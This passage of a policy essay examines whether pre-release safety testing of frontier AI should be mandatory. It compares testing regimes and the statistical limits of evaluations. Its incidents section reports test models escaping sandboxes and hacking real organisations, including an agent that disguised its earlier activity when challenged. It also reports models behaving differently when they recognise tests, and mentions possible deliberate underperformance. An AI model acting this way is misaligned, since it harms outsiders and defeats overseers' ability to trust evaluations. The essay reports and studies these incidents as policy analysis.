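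The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of the deadlines depends on a model launch, so a company could release a new model before its auditor has finished.

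The federal system is the closest of these to the British one, since both rely on companies' consent and neither penalises refusal. But most of the leading Western developers are American, and the US government can use export controls, government contracts and political pressure on them. When it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold models from AISI, it had far more influence over the companies than the British government did.

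### Bills that would make release depend on testing

Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that could include code, training data and the model's weights. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

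The bill would bar developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the programme. It does not require a pass mark or the energy secretary's consent, so a developer that cooperated fully and got a terrible result could apparently still release its model. This makes the bill an access duty with a very strong penalty, although people often describe it as a ban on releasing untested models. Peter Kyle proposed something similar for Britain in 2024, but he never published a bill or announced a penalty on this scale.

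The Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different bill on 24 September 2026. It would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Neither bill had become law by 6 December.

### The rules side by side

The table shows the rules for general-purpose frontier models as of 6 December 2026. New York's rules take effect in January 2027, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is only a proposal.

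| Regime | Who must test | Who sees the results | Must release wait? | Who can stop it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it has signed the code | The AI Office, by launch day under the code or on demand | Only until the developer has done its own assessment | The Commission, if it finds a breach or a serious risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
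| China | The provider, mainly for content, and officials can test too | The internet regulator | Yes, for services to the mainland public | The internet regulator | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| California | Nobody, unless the developer's own framework promises tests | The public gets summaries, and state officials get summaries on internal use | No | Nobody under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
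| New York | Nobody, unless the developer's own framework promises tests | The public gets summaries, and a state office gets summaries on internal use | No, once the developer has filed its disclosure statement | Nobody on safety grounds under the RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| US federal framework | Nobody, but a developer can offer its model | Federal agencies | No, but a developer can agree to give up to 30 days' access | Nobody under the order, though officials used other powers in June 2026 | None |
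| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer must take part in federal testing | The Department of Energy | Yes, until the developer complies with the programme | The federal government, if the developer does not take part | At least $1 million a day |
| UK | Nobody | AISI, if the developer agrees | No | Nobody on general safety grounds | None |

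## How much can testing before release show?

A legal duty to test a model is only as useful as the test. Tests before release are good at showing that a model can do something dangerous, but much worse at showing that it can't, or that it will behave well once millions of people are using it. In the summer of 2026, some tests also did damage when the models being tested broke into the computers of real organisations.

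### Finding a dangerous ability, and failing to find one

GPT-5.5 showed that it could take over AISI's simulated corporate network by doing so in two of ten attempts. The eight failures do not cancel the two successes, because an attacker can try again. Testers still have to check whether the model saw the answers during training or looked them up, and consider how closely the simulation resembles a real target. But once they have confirmed a success, later failures cannot show that the model lacked the ability.

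A failed attempt proves less, because it shows only that the model did not complete the task with those instructions, tools and computing power. Someone else might write better instructions, connect the model to specialist software, let it work for a week or retrain it on examples. Testers try to do these things first, and they leave a margin for whatever they have missed. This lets them draw sound conclusions about weaker models. A model that gets lost in a small practice network even with an expert's hints, for example, is very unlikely to be able to take over a power company's systems.

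For the strongest models the margin is disappearing, at least in tests of whether AI can do AI research. In June 2026, before Anthropic launched Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not set a bound because it did not have enough hard tasks ready.

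METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR also relied on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. This approach is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion partly a forecast, and a regulator would need to know that before treating it as a test result.

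The problem remained in the autumn. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities named in the title were also becoming harder to measure. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

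When outside assessors run short of hard tests, they rely more on information from the developer. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR used its own tests as a supplement. An assessor in that position can judge whether the company's account is consistent, but will struggle to catch a mistake in it.

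### The arithmetic of rare failures

Testers also want to know how often a model does something it shouldn't, which takes many trials to measure if failures are rare. A model that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of completing a test of 1,000 conversations without a failure.

If testers run *n* independent trials and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When they see none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. At any higher rate, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

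The bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
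| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The right-hand column shows the worst outcome that is still plausible after a test that finds no failures. The real number could be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million trials with no failures found. At two minutes per answer, a person would need 100,000 hours, or about 60 working years, to check them all. Developers therefore use other AI models to check the answers, but those models make mistakes too. If the checker misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

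How much this matters depends on how harmful the failure is. A company can tolerate 1,000 rude answers a day. If one failure could kill dozens of people, no practical number of trials will give enough assurance by itself. The developer also needs another argument, for example that the model lacks the ability or that a separate system would block the attempt.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both conditions are hard to meet. Testing 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 questions may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would put the bound at about 10%. Customers write in dozens of languages, paste in enormous documents and leave agents running overnight, and nobody knows before launch how common each of these uses will be.

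The calculation is irrelevant to deliberate misuse, because an attacker searches for a request that works rather than sending requests at random. Once they find one, they can reuse it or share it. A better measure is how much time and skill it takes to find such a request, which is why AISI reports the hours its experts needed to break a model's safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a very large number of trials can mislead testers if the model can distinguish tests from real use, as the leading models often could by 2025. That year, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to sort them. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. Both models and people were better at spotting tests when the task involved acting as an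 agent.

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, studied covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They found that models misbehaved less when they treated the situation as a test in their written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved somewhat worse in some tests when they suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test.

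Neither experiment showed that a model was concealing a plan. A model might behave better in a test because contrived situations look like ones from its safety training. Either way, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour after release.

Evaluation awareness remained a concern in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common, and its models' hidden abilities stronger, than the company believed.

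Testers can reduce the problem by building more realistic tests. They can also read the model's chain of thought for signs of suspicion, though this catches only the suspicions that the model writes down. A third option is to repeat Anthropic's experiment and suppress the internal patterns, which requires the deepest level of access. Capability tests are less affected, because a model that recognises a hacking exercise will normally still try to succeed. A model that deliberately underperformed would be an exception, which is one reason Anthropic worries about hidden abilities.

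### The incidents of July and August 2026

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models being tested had acted against outsiders.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped an internal test of hacking skill and broken into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI had given the models no direct internet access, but they found a way online through a previously unknown software flaw. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

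Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI later found that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, plus a few more accounts during other tests. The stolen answers made the test score useless, but the models demonstrated more hacking ability in the break-in than the test required.

The news led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The tests belonged to Irregular, an outside firm that builds hacking exercises for AI companies. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

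In the most serious case, which involved Claude Opus 4.7, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. In four runs the model attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose systems the model then entered. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

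AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes the ten runs in which agents acted against outsiders. According to the report, the agent behind the fake identities edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the first alert, but the agents had been active since 25 July. Also on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular exercise, again because the website had the same name as an invented target.

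The models' beliefs are hard to establish. Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that publishing its software would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then dismissed that possibility, partly because it took the computers' date of 2026 as a sign that the scene was staged. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic warned against reading a trend into three isolated cases. AISI could not determine when its agents understood that they were affecting real people.

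This uncertainty makes the results hard to use. A model that treats a test as a game may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, so the test can exaggerate a danger as well as hide one. Testers' errors add to the difficulty. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by permitted means. But agents also went beyond what was permitted when they had the instructions they needed, so the faults explain only part of this behaviour.

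On 30 July, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described those incidents and AISI's as both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A release decision made in early August would have relied on Anthropic's earlier, milder interpretation.

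The incidents also show that a failure rate means little outside the test that produced it. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and a random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had an 88% chance of containing none of the six. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs. Those runs were not independent, because later agents found and used instructions and accounts that one agent had left online. If they had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. Neither one in 23,500 nor nine in 43 is an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack someone while doing ordinary work for a customer.

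Tests of this kind are risky because they give a model with disabled filters a hard goal in realistic surroundings. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what happened in its three cases. If so, outsiders suffered these break-ins because of the tests. A law that led more organisations to run such tests would create more opportunities for the same accident, unless it also made them contain the models properly. After the accident, AISI began to build monitoring that can stop an agent during a run and started checking that each task has a permitted solution. Both precautions are sensible for any tester.

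### Days to test, months to understand

Understanding the incidents took far longer than outside testers usually get before a launch. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, half of what is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. METR called its assessment preliminary. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

AISI discovered its agents' behaviour on 28 July. Anthropic published its analysis of what the episode revealed about Mythos 5's alignment 12 weeks later, on 23 October, even though it had built the model and had better access to it than any outsider. If a worrying result appears on the last day of a two-week testing window, the testers can report it but probably can't explain it.

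They may also have the evidence and miss it. In its July review, Anthropic overlooked a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Few regulators could search on that scale, and none could do it in 10 days.

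More time for testing before launch would not catch problems introduced by later updates. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The results of OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, but none of the tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. An assessment of the original GPT-4o a year earlier could not have caught this problem.

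Safeguards can also lapse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Because of the gap, the company revised its earlier rating of some chemical and biological risks. A test at launch shows only whether the filters work that day, so somebody has to keep checking that the company has left them on.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

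Because each test has gaps, developers combine the results into a broader argument that a model is safe enough. Anthropic's August 2026 report, at 186 pages, is one of the most detailed examples. Its section on misalignment covers the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It expected its monitoring and other controls to stop most of the remaining dangers, but thought they were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it had missed severe misalignment.

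The company rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published their review of this section. They described the review as relatively lightweight. They checked the argument in the internal report and did not test the models again.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

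This agreement on "low" was fragile. The limited capability of the models of July 2026 is a good reason for reassurance about them, but that reason weakens as models become more capable. METR's other work that year suggested that judging a new model's capability was also getting harder. A company could therefore have a much weaker case for release a year later, even if it repeated the same tests and got equally good results on alignment.

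Deeper access helps assessors more than it helps the public. Anthropic shared extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up its own research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. That may be true, and METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to weigh it. A court or parliamentary committee would have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence it could not see.

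### What a legal decision could rest on

Pre-release tests provide much better evidence for intervening than for declaring a model safe. Tests of Heron, the imaginary model, found that it could break into a simulated water company and that its filters failed after two days of attack. Both findings are specific, and another team could try to reproduce them. Heron's developer could dispute how realistic the simulation was, and experts could examine that too. An official would have solid evidence for ordering the developer to strengthen the filters, and a second test could show whether the repair had stopped the known attack.

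Testers can also establish whether a new model does better at a set of dangerous tasks than one already on the market, or whether its filters take longer to break than its predecessor's. Such comparisons could justify a lighter assessment for a minor update. Testers can rule out a dangerous ability when a model falls well short of it despite expert help and retraining. Close to a risk threshold, they can certify only how long experts searched for the ability without finding it, and what access and computing power they had. A law could require such a search and specify it in some detail, but an official would still have to decide whether it was enough.

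Tests cannot yet establish that a failure is rarer than about one in several thousand uses, unless developers can run and check huge numbers of realistic trials. They also cannot show that a model will behave the same way when nothing indicates that it is being tested, or that next month's version will be as safe as this one. If a statute required proof of any of these before release, no developer could honestly comply, and officials would have to either refuse every model or accept overconfident reports. Officials can still reach a decision on these questions, but it would be a judgement from incomplete evidence about one set of models at one date, like the one METR made in October.

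## What is the case for making it mandatory?

Safety tests may be worth requiring even if they cannot prove a model safe, because someone has to decide whether to release the model based on whatever evidence exists. Supporters of a mandate think developers left to themselves will gather too little evidence, or release the model anyway.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, made the case early, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They described three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release; developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model already in use; and abilities spread quickly, through theft, imitation or open release. They called self-regulation an important first step, but argued that governments would have to ensure that safety standards existed, make developers report to a regulator and enforce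 compliance. They discussed licensing as one option.

Much of this was a forecast in 2023. Since then, AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it tested up to the end of 2025, and METR has run short of tasks hard enough to show what the best models cannot do. Anderljung and colleagues concentrated on the decision to deploy a model, but many advocates now also want outsiders inside the company while it is still building the model.

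### The people at risk have no say

A developer earns the revenue from a release, but an attacker may use the model against a hospital that never bought it. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. If the developer expects to pay for only a small part of the damage, it will test less than the public would want, so the law should require the additional testing.

Suppose another month of testing would cost the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, £30 million in lost sales, and would cut the chance of a £10 billion attack from 2% to 1%. The extra month would reduce the expected damage to society by £100 million. But if the developer expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, the month would save it just £10 million, less than the sales it would lose, so it launches now.

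On the same figures, the developer would also do the extra month of testing, without any rule about release, if courts made it pay for all the damage. The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in 1984. Liability works better when the company knows more about the risk than a regulator does, which is usually true of AI developers. Regulation works better when the company could not pay for the full harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

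The largest developers could pay for the damage from a £10 billion attack, though not for every catastrophe that worries AISI. They could more easily escape a lawsuit, because the attack would be carried out by a criminal who may never be caught. Insurance may not cover the losses either. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute writes in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* that the law on these models is so unclear that major insurers want to exclude AI risks. Better liability law would weaken this argument for a mandate, but Britain has not passed any.

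### Some releases are permanent

The second argument is that a check can fully protect the public only if it comes before release, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, and someone may discover a dangerous ability only later. The number of copies can be enormous. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

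The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a general version of this argument in 1974. They showed that when a choice is irreversible, waiting has extra value because it keeps the other option open while people learn more. But that value depends on learning something, so the delay has to include tests.

Critics who share the worry about dangerous models think checking them at release is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also sabotage its successor while still inside the company. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees throughout development. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it has been preparing to do the work, but the summer's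 incidents support its argument.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He expects wide use to help developers improve alignment. A rule that delayed release without restricting internal use would work against this, because a company's own staff would have longer to use a model that nobody outside could examine.

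Neither objection helps much in deciding whether to publish a model's weights. A hosted release, which the developer can withdraw, would also provide the benefit Patel describes, and the earlier checks Apollo proposes would not remove the need for a final check before publication.

### Waiting costs more when rivals do not wait

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety even if all of them would prefer to be careful. The argument assumes that a company loses customers by testing for longer than its rivals, and that all the companies would be better off if everyone took the time. If both are true, a rule that applies to every company would let them all test for longer without losing customers to each other.

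The table gives one company's profit, in made-up units, for each combination of choices. When both companies rush, each earns less than if both had waited, because an accident is more likely and would damage the whole industry.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10 | 5 |
| Company releases now | 12 | 8 |

The company earns 2 or 3 units more by releasing now than by waiting, depending on what the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both release early and earn 8 units when they could have earned 10 by waiting. A penalty of more than 3 units for releasing early makes waiting the better choice for both.

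Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has behaved roughly as this model predicts. According to Patel, Amodei suggested a law barring companies from using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one for 60 to 90 days at first, and perhaps much longer later. For Anthropic alone, he committed to 14 days, as an experiment. The proposal covers internal research, not release, but the incentive is the same.

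The rule is weaker if even one competitor can ignore it, because the others are then back in the right-hand column, where waiting earns 5. A British law could bind every company that sells in Britain, including American ones, but it would not stop them racing each other elsewhere. The invented profits may also exaggerate the pressure not to wait. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in spring 2026 although no law required it to, which suggests that a company will sometimes wait alone if it thinks the danger is great enough.

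### Developers should not be the only judges

A developer has a strong commercial interest in finding its model safe, and it holds most of the evidence. Outsiders cannot tell an honest mistake from a self-serving one unless someone independent also sees that evidence. So the developer should not be the only judge of whether its tests were good enough. Parker makes a related complaint on behalf of customers, who cannot look inside the models they buy.

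More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that tries to define what makes an evaluator independent. The signatories say AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control, and they want several evaluator organisations to work inside each company and publish their disagreements. They addressed the letter to the companies, but a legislature could write the same conditions into law.

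METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold shows why a second opinion is useful, though not that the second opinion was right. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra values outside evaluators but thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant can check a company's books against agreed standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

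If Cotra is right, a law that lets an outside expert decide may just replace one private judgement with another. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that many people can argue about it and standards can develop. Publication would be harder when the evidence includes a working attack or, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, commercial secrets.

### Volunteers are the wrong sample

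A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to avoid a test. If testing is optional, nobody outside the company may see the models that most need it. A compulsory scheme would include them. The Commons committee's complaint that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing supports this argument, as do the gaps in AISI's access.

Companies that do volunteer can also reduce what they offer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House accord, and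 they may well do so. Because no law covered the matter, OpenAI could choose which of its promises to measure itself against.

Economic theory has a reply to this argument. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that voluntary disclosure can, under some conditions, work almost as well as a mandate. The company with the best test result publishes it. Customers then assume that silent companies did worse, so the company with the next-best result publishes too, and this continues until only the company with the worst result has a reason to stay silent.

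The conditions do not hold in Britain. Customers would need to know which companies had refused a test, but ministers will not say which models AISI has tested. Customers would also have to care about a refusal, and the person choosing a chatbot is rarely the person at risk from a cyber attack. Publishing a list of tested models would help with the first problem without requiring an approval system.

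A mandate, like a voluntary scheme, could miss the least willing company, because British law may not easily reach it. A voluntary scheme can also cover more of the danger than the number of companies that stay out suggests, because Anthropic and OpenAI build many of the most capable models and have usually cooperated with AISI.

### Governments need time to prepare

The last argument is that defenders need early warning. When a new model can find software flaws much faster than people can, hospitals and energy companies have to repair their systems before attackers gain the same ability. Developers know first but may prefer to say nothing before a launch, so the law should make them tell the government.

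Officials can pass on a list of flaws in a day, but an organisation with old equipment may take months to fix them, in which case a 30-day warning would help only the best prepared. The government also has mixed motives, because intelligence agencies use undisclosed software flaws for spying. In 2018 GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, published how it decides whether to report a flaw for repair or keep it. It discloses flaws by default, but officials make the exceptions in secret. A law that sent early evidence to the state would have to specify what officials may do with it, or foreign developers could reasonably fear that they were supplying a spy agency.

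### What the head of MI6 asked for

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, used two of these arguments at the Doha Forum in Qatar. She warned that more available and autonomous tools, arriving at a time of international tension, might bring "unprecedented danger" (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*).

Lin reports that the MI6 chief asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, to put defenders first when a model has serious offensive abilities, and to keep a human at the point of decision as AI systems gain autonomy. She wanted early testing because "released models cannot be recalled". *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her account of how defenders had raced in recent weeks to patch flaws discovered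 by AI. She also observed that AISI receives 0.004% of global spending on AI.

She was asking for a norm. ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports her saying that regulation would lag behind the technology, so containing the threats "requires us not to wait to be compelled". In the meantime, she wanted "an adaptive moral framework". She looked to the UK's G20 presidency for a global agreement and thought Britain and China could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, and testing and evaluation. She did not ask Parliament for a statute, so Reynolds did not contradict her when he rejected mandatory testing the next day.

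Her speech still helps the case for a mandate, because the head of an intelligence service endorsed two of the argument's premises. But if regulation is bound to lag, that is also a reason to doubt that a detailed statute would keep up.

### Medicines and aircraft

Supporters of mandatory approval often point out that nobody may sell a new medicine or fly passengers in a new type of airliner without official permission. The comparison is useful mainly for the details of how those approvals work.

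In the UK, a company needs permission before it gives a new medicine to the first volunteer, and a marketing authorisation from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency before it can sell the medicine. The agency judges quality, safety and effectiveness for a stated use and dose. The main evidence normally comes from trials that compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not, often several thousand people in all.

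The rule of three applies to these trials just as it does to AI tests. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after tens of millions of people had used it, because a longer trial had found more heart attacks and strokes. Regulators approve drugs despite this uncertainty because they can weigh a measured benefit for a particular illness against the risk, and because doctors keep reporting side effects afterwards.

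Aviation authorities set a much stricter standard. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, so engineers calculate the failure rate instead. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

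That calculation requires known parts that fail independently. Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Developers add separate layers of protection, but an attacker looks for a method that gets past all of them, as AISI did with GPT-5.

Even in aviation, approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. The American regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees, and it did not fully understand flight-control software that a single faulty sensor could trigger. Two crashes killed 346 people before authorities around the world grounded the aircraft. They could ground them all because they knew where each one was, but nobody could locate every copy of a model whose weights were public.

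A general-purpose model also has no stated use, so an official could not weigh better legal letters against the risk of a pathogen the way a drug regulator weighs pain relief against heart attacks. The model may also change soon after approval. Medicines and aircraft show that societies accept permission before release when the harm is grave and an authority has standards to apply, and frontier AI meets the first condition better than the second.

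The comparison with drug regulation is stronger at the testing stage. Drug companies need official approval to begin human trials because the trials themselves can hurt people. The AI tests of July 2026 also hurt outsiders, but they did not need any authority's approval.

### What the public says

British polls find large majorities for regulation, though few ask about frontier models specifically. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced AI models by AISI, 87% supported a "safety regime" for AI development and 71% supported a licensing regime. YouGov conducted the poll online on 16 and 17 January 2025, questioning 2,344 UK adults and weighting the answers to represent the adult population. The 11-point gap between testing and licensing is too large to be sampling error, so some people apparently support mandatory testing but not licensing.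 ControlAI campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and its summary paraphrases the questions.

A later poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child abuse images, asked about products in general. Four in five UK adults wanted the government to ensure that AI is safe by design and to introduce mandatory testing for harms before release (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*). Because the result combines two demands, it doesn't show how many people would back testing alone.

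The largest of these surveys covered 3,513 UK residents. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. National Technology's *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI* reports that 88% in the same survey thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. They could have that power without having to approve products before launch. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that the institute polled again in late 2025 and found 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

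These results make it hard to argue that voters would resent a testing law. They offer little guidance on its design, because a person who supports mandatory tests may view a week-long test very differently from one that delays a useful product by a year.

### How far up the ladder each argument reaches

| Argument | Rung it supports | Does it justify approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders bear the harm | Testing duty, with a set standard | Partly, because a developer with too little reason to test also has too little reason to act on a bad result |
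| Some releases are permanent | Approval for open weights, access duty for hosted models | Yes for open weights, if the tests can inform the decision. For hosted models, a power to withdraw them may be enough |
| Competition punishes waiting | Notice-and-wait duty | No, because rivals only need to face the same delay |
| Developers judge themselves | Access duty, with publication of the findings | Only if outsiders should make the decision as well as check the evidence |
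| Volunteers are the wrong sample | Access duty | No, because it concerns who takes part and not who decides |
| Governments need warning | Submission duty and notice-and-wait duty | No, because defenders need information and time, and official consent supplies neither |

The case for letting an authority refuse a release is therefore strongest for open-weight models. Most of the other arguments support requiring evidence, access or time. A legislature that accepted them could require all three and still let developers make the final decision on hosted models, perhaps allowing officials to intervene if a developer ignored a serious finding.

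## What is the case against making it mandatory?

Few prominent opponents of a mandate object to testing itself. Many were responding to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, who said in May 2026 that the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, as medicines are. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, called this the wrong response, but also wanted Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate models. In Britain, Reynolds also worried that extra rules could make American systems harder to obtain, according to EconoTimes.

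### Safety depends on how people use a model

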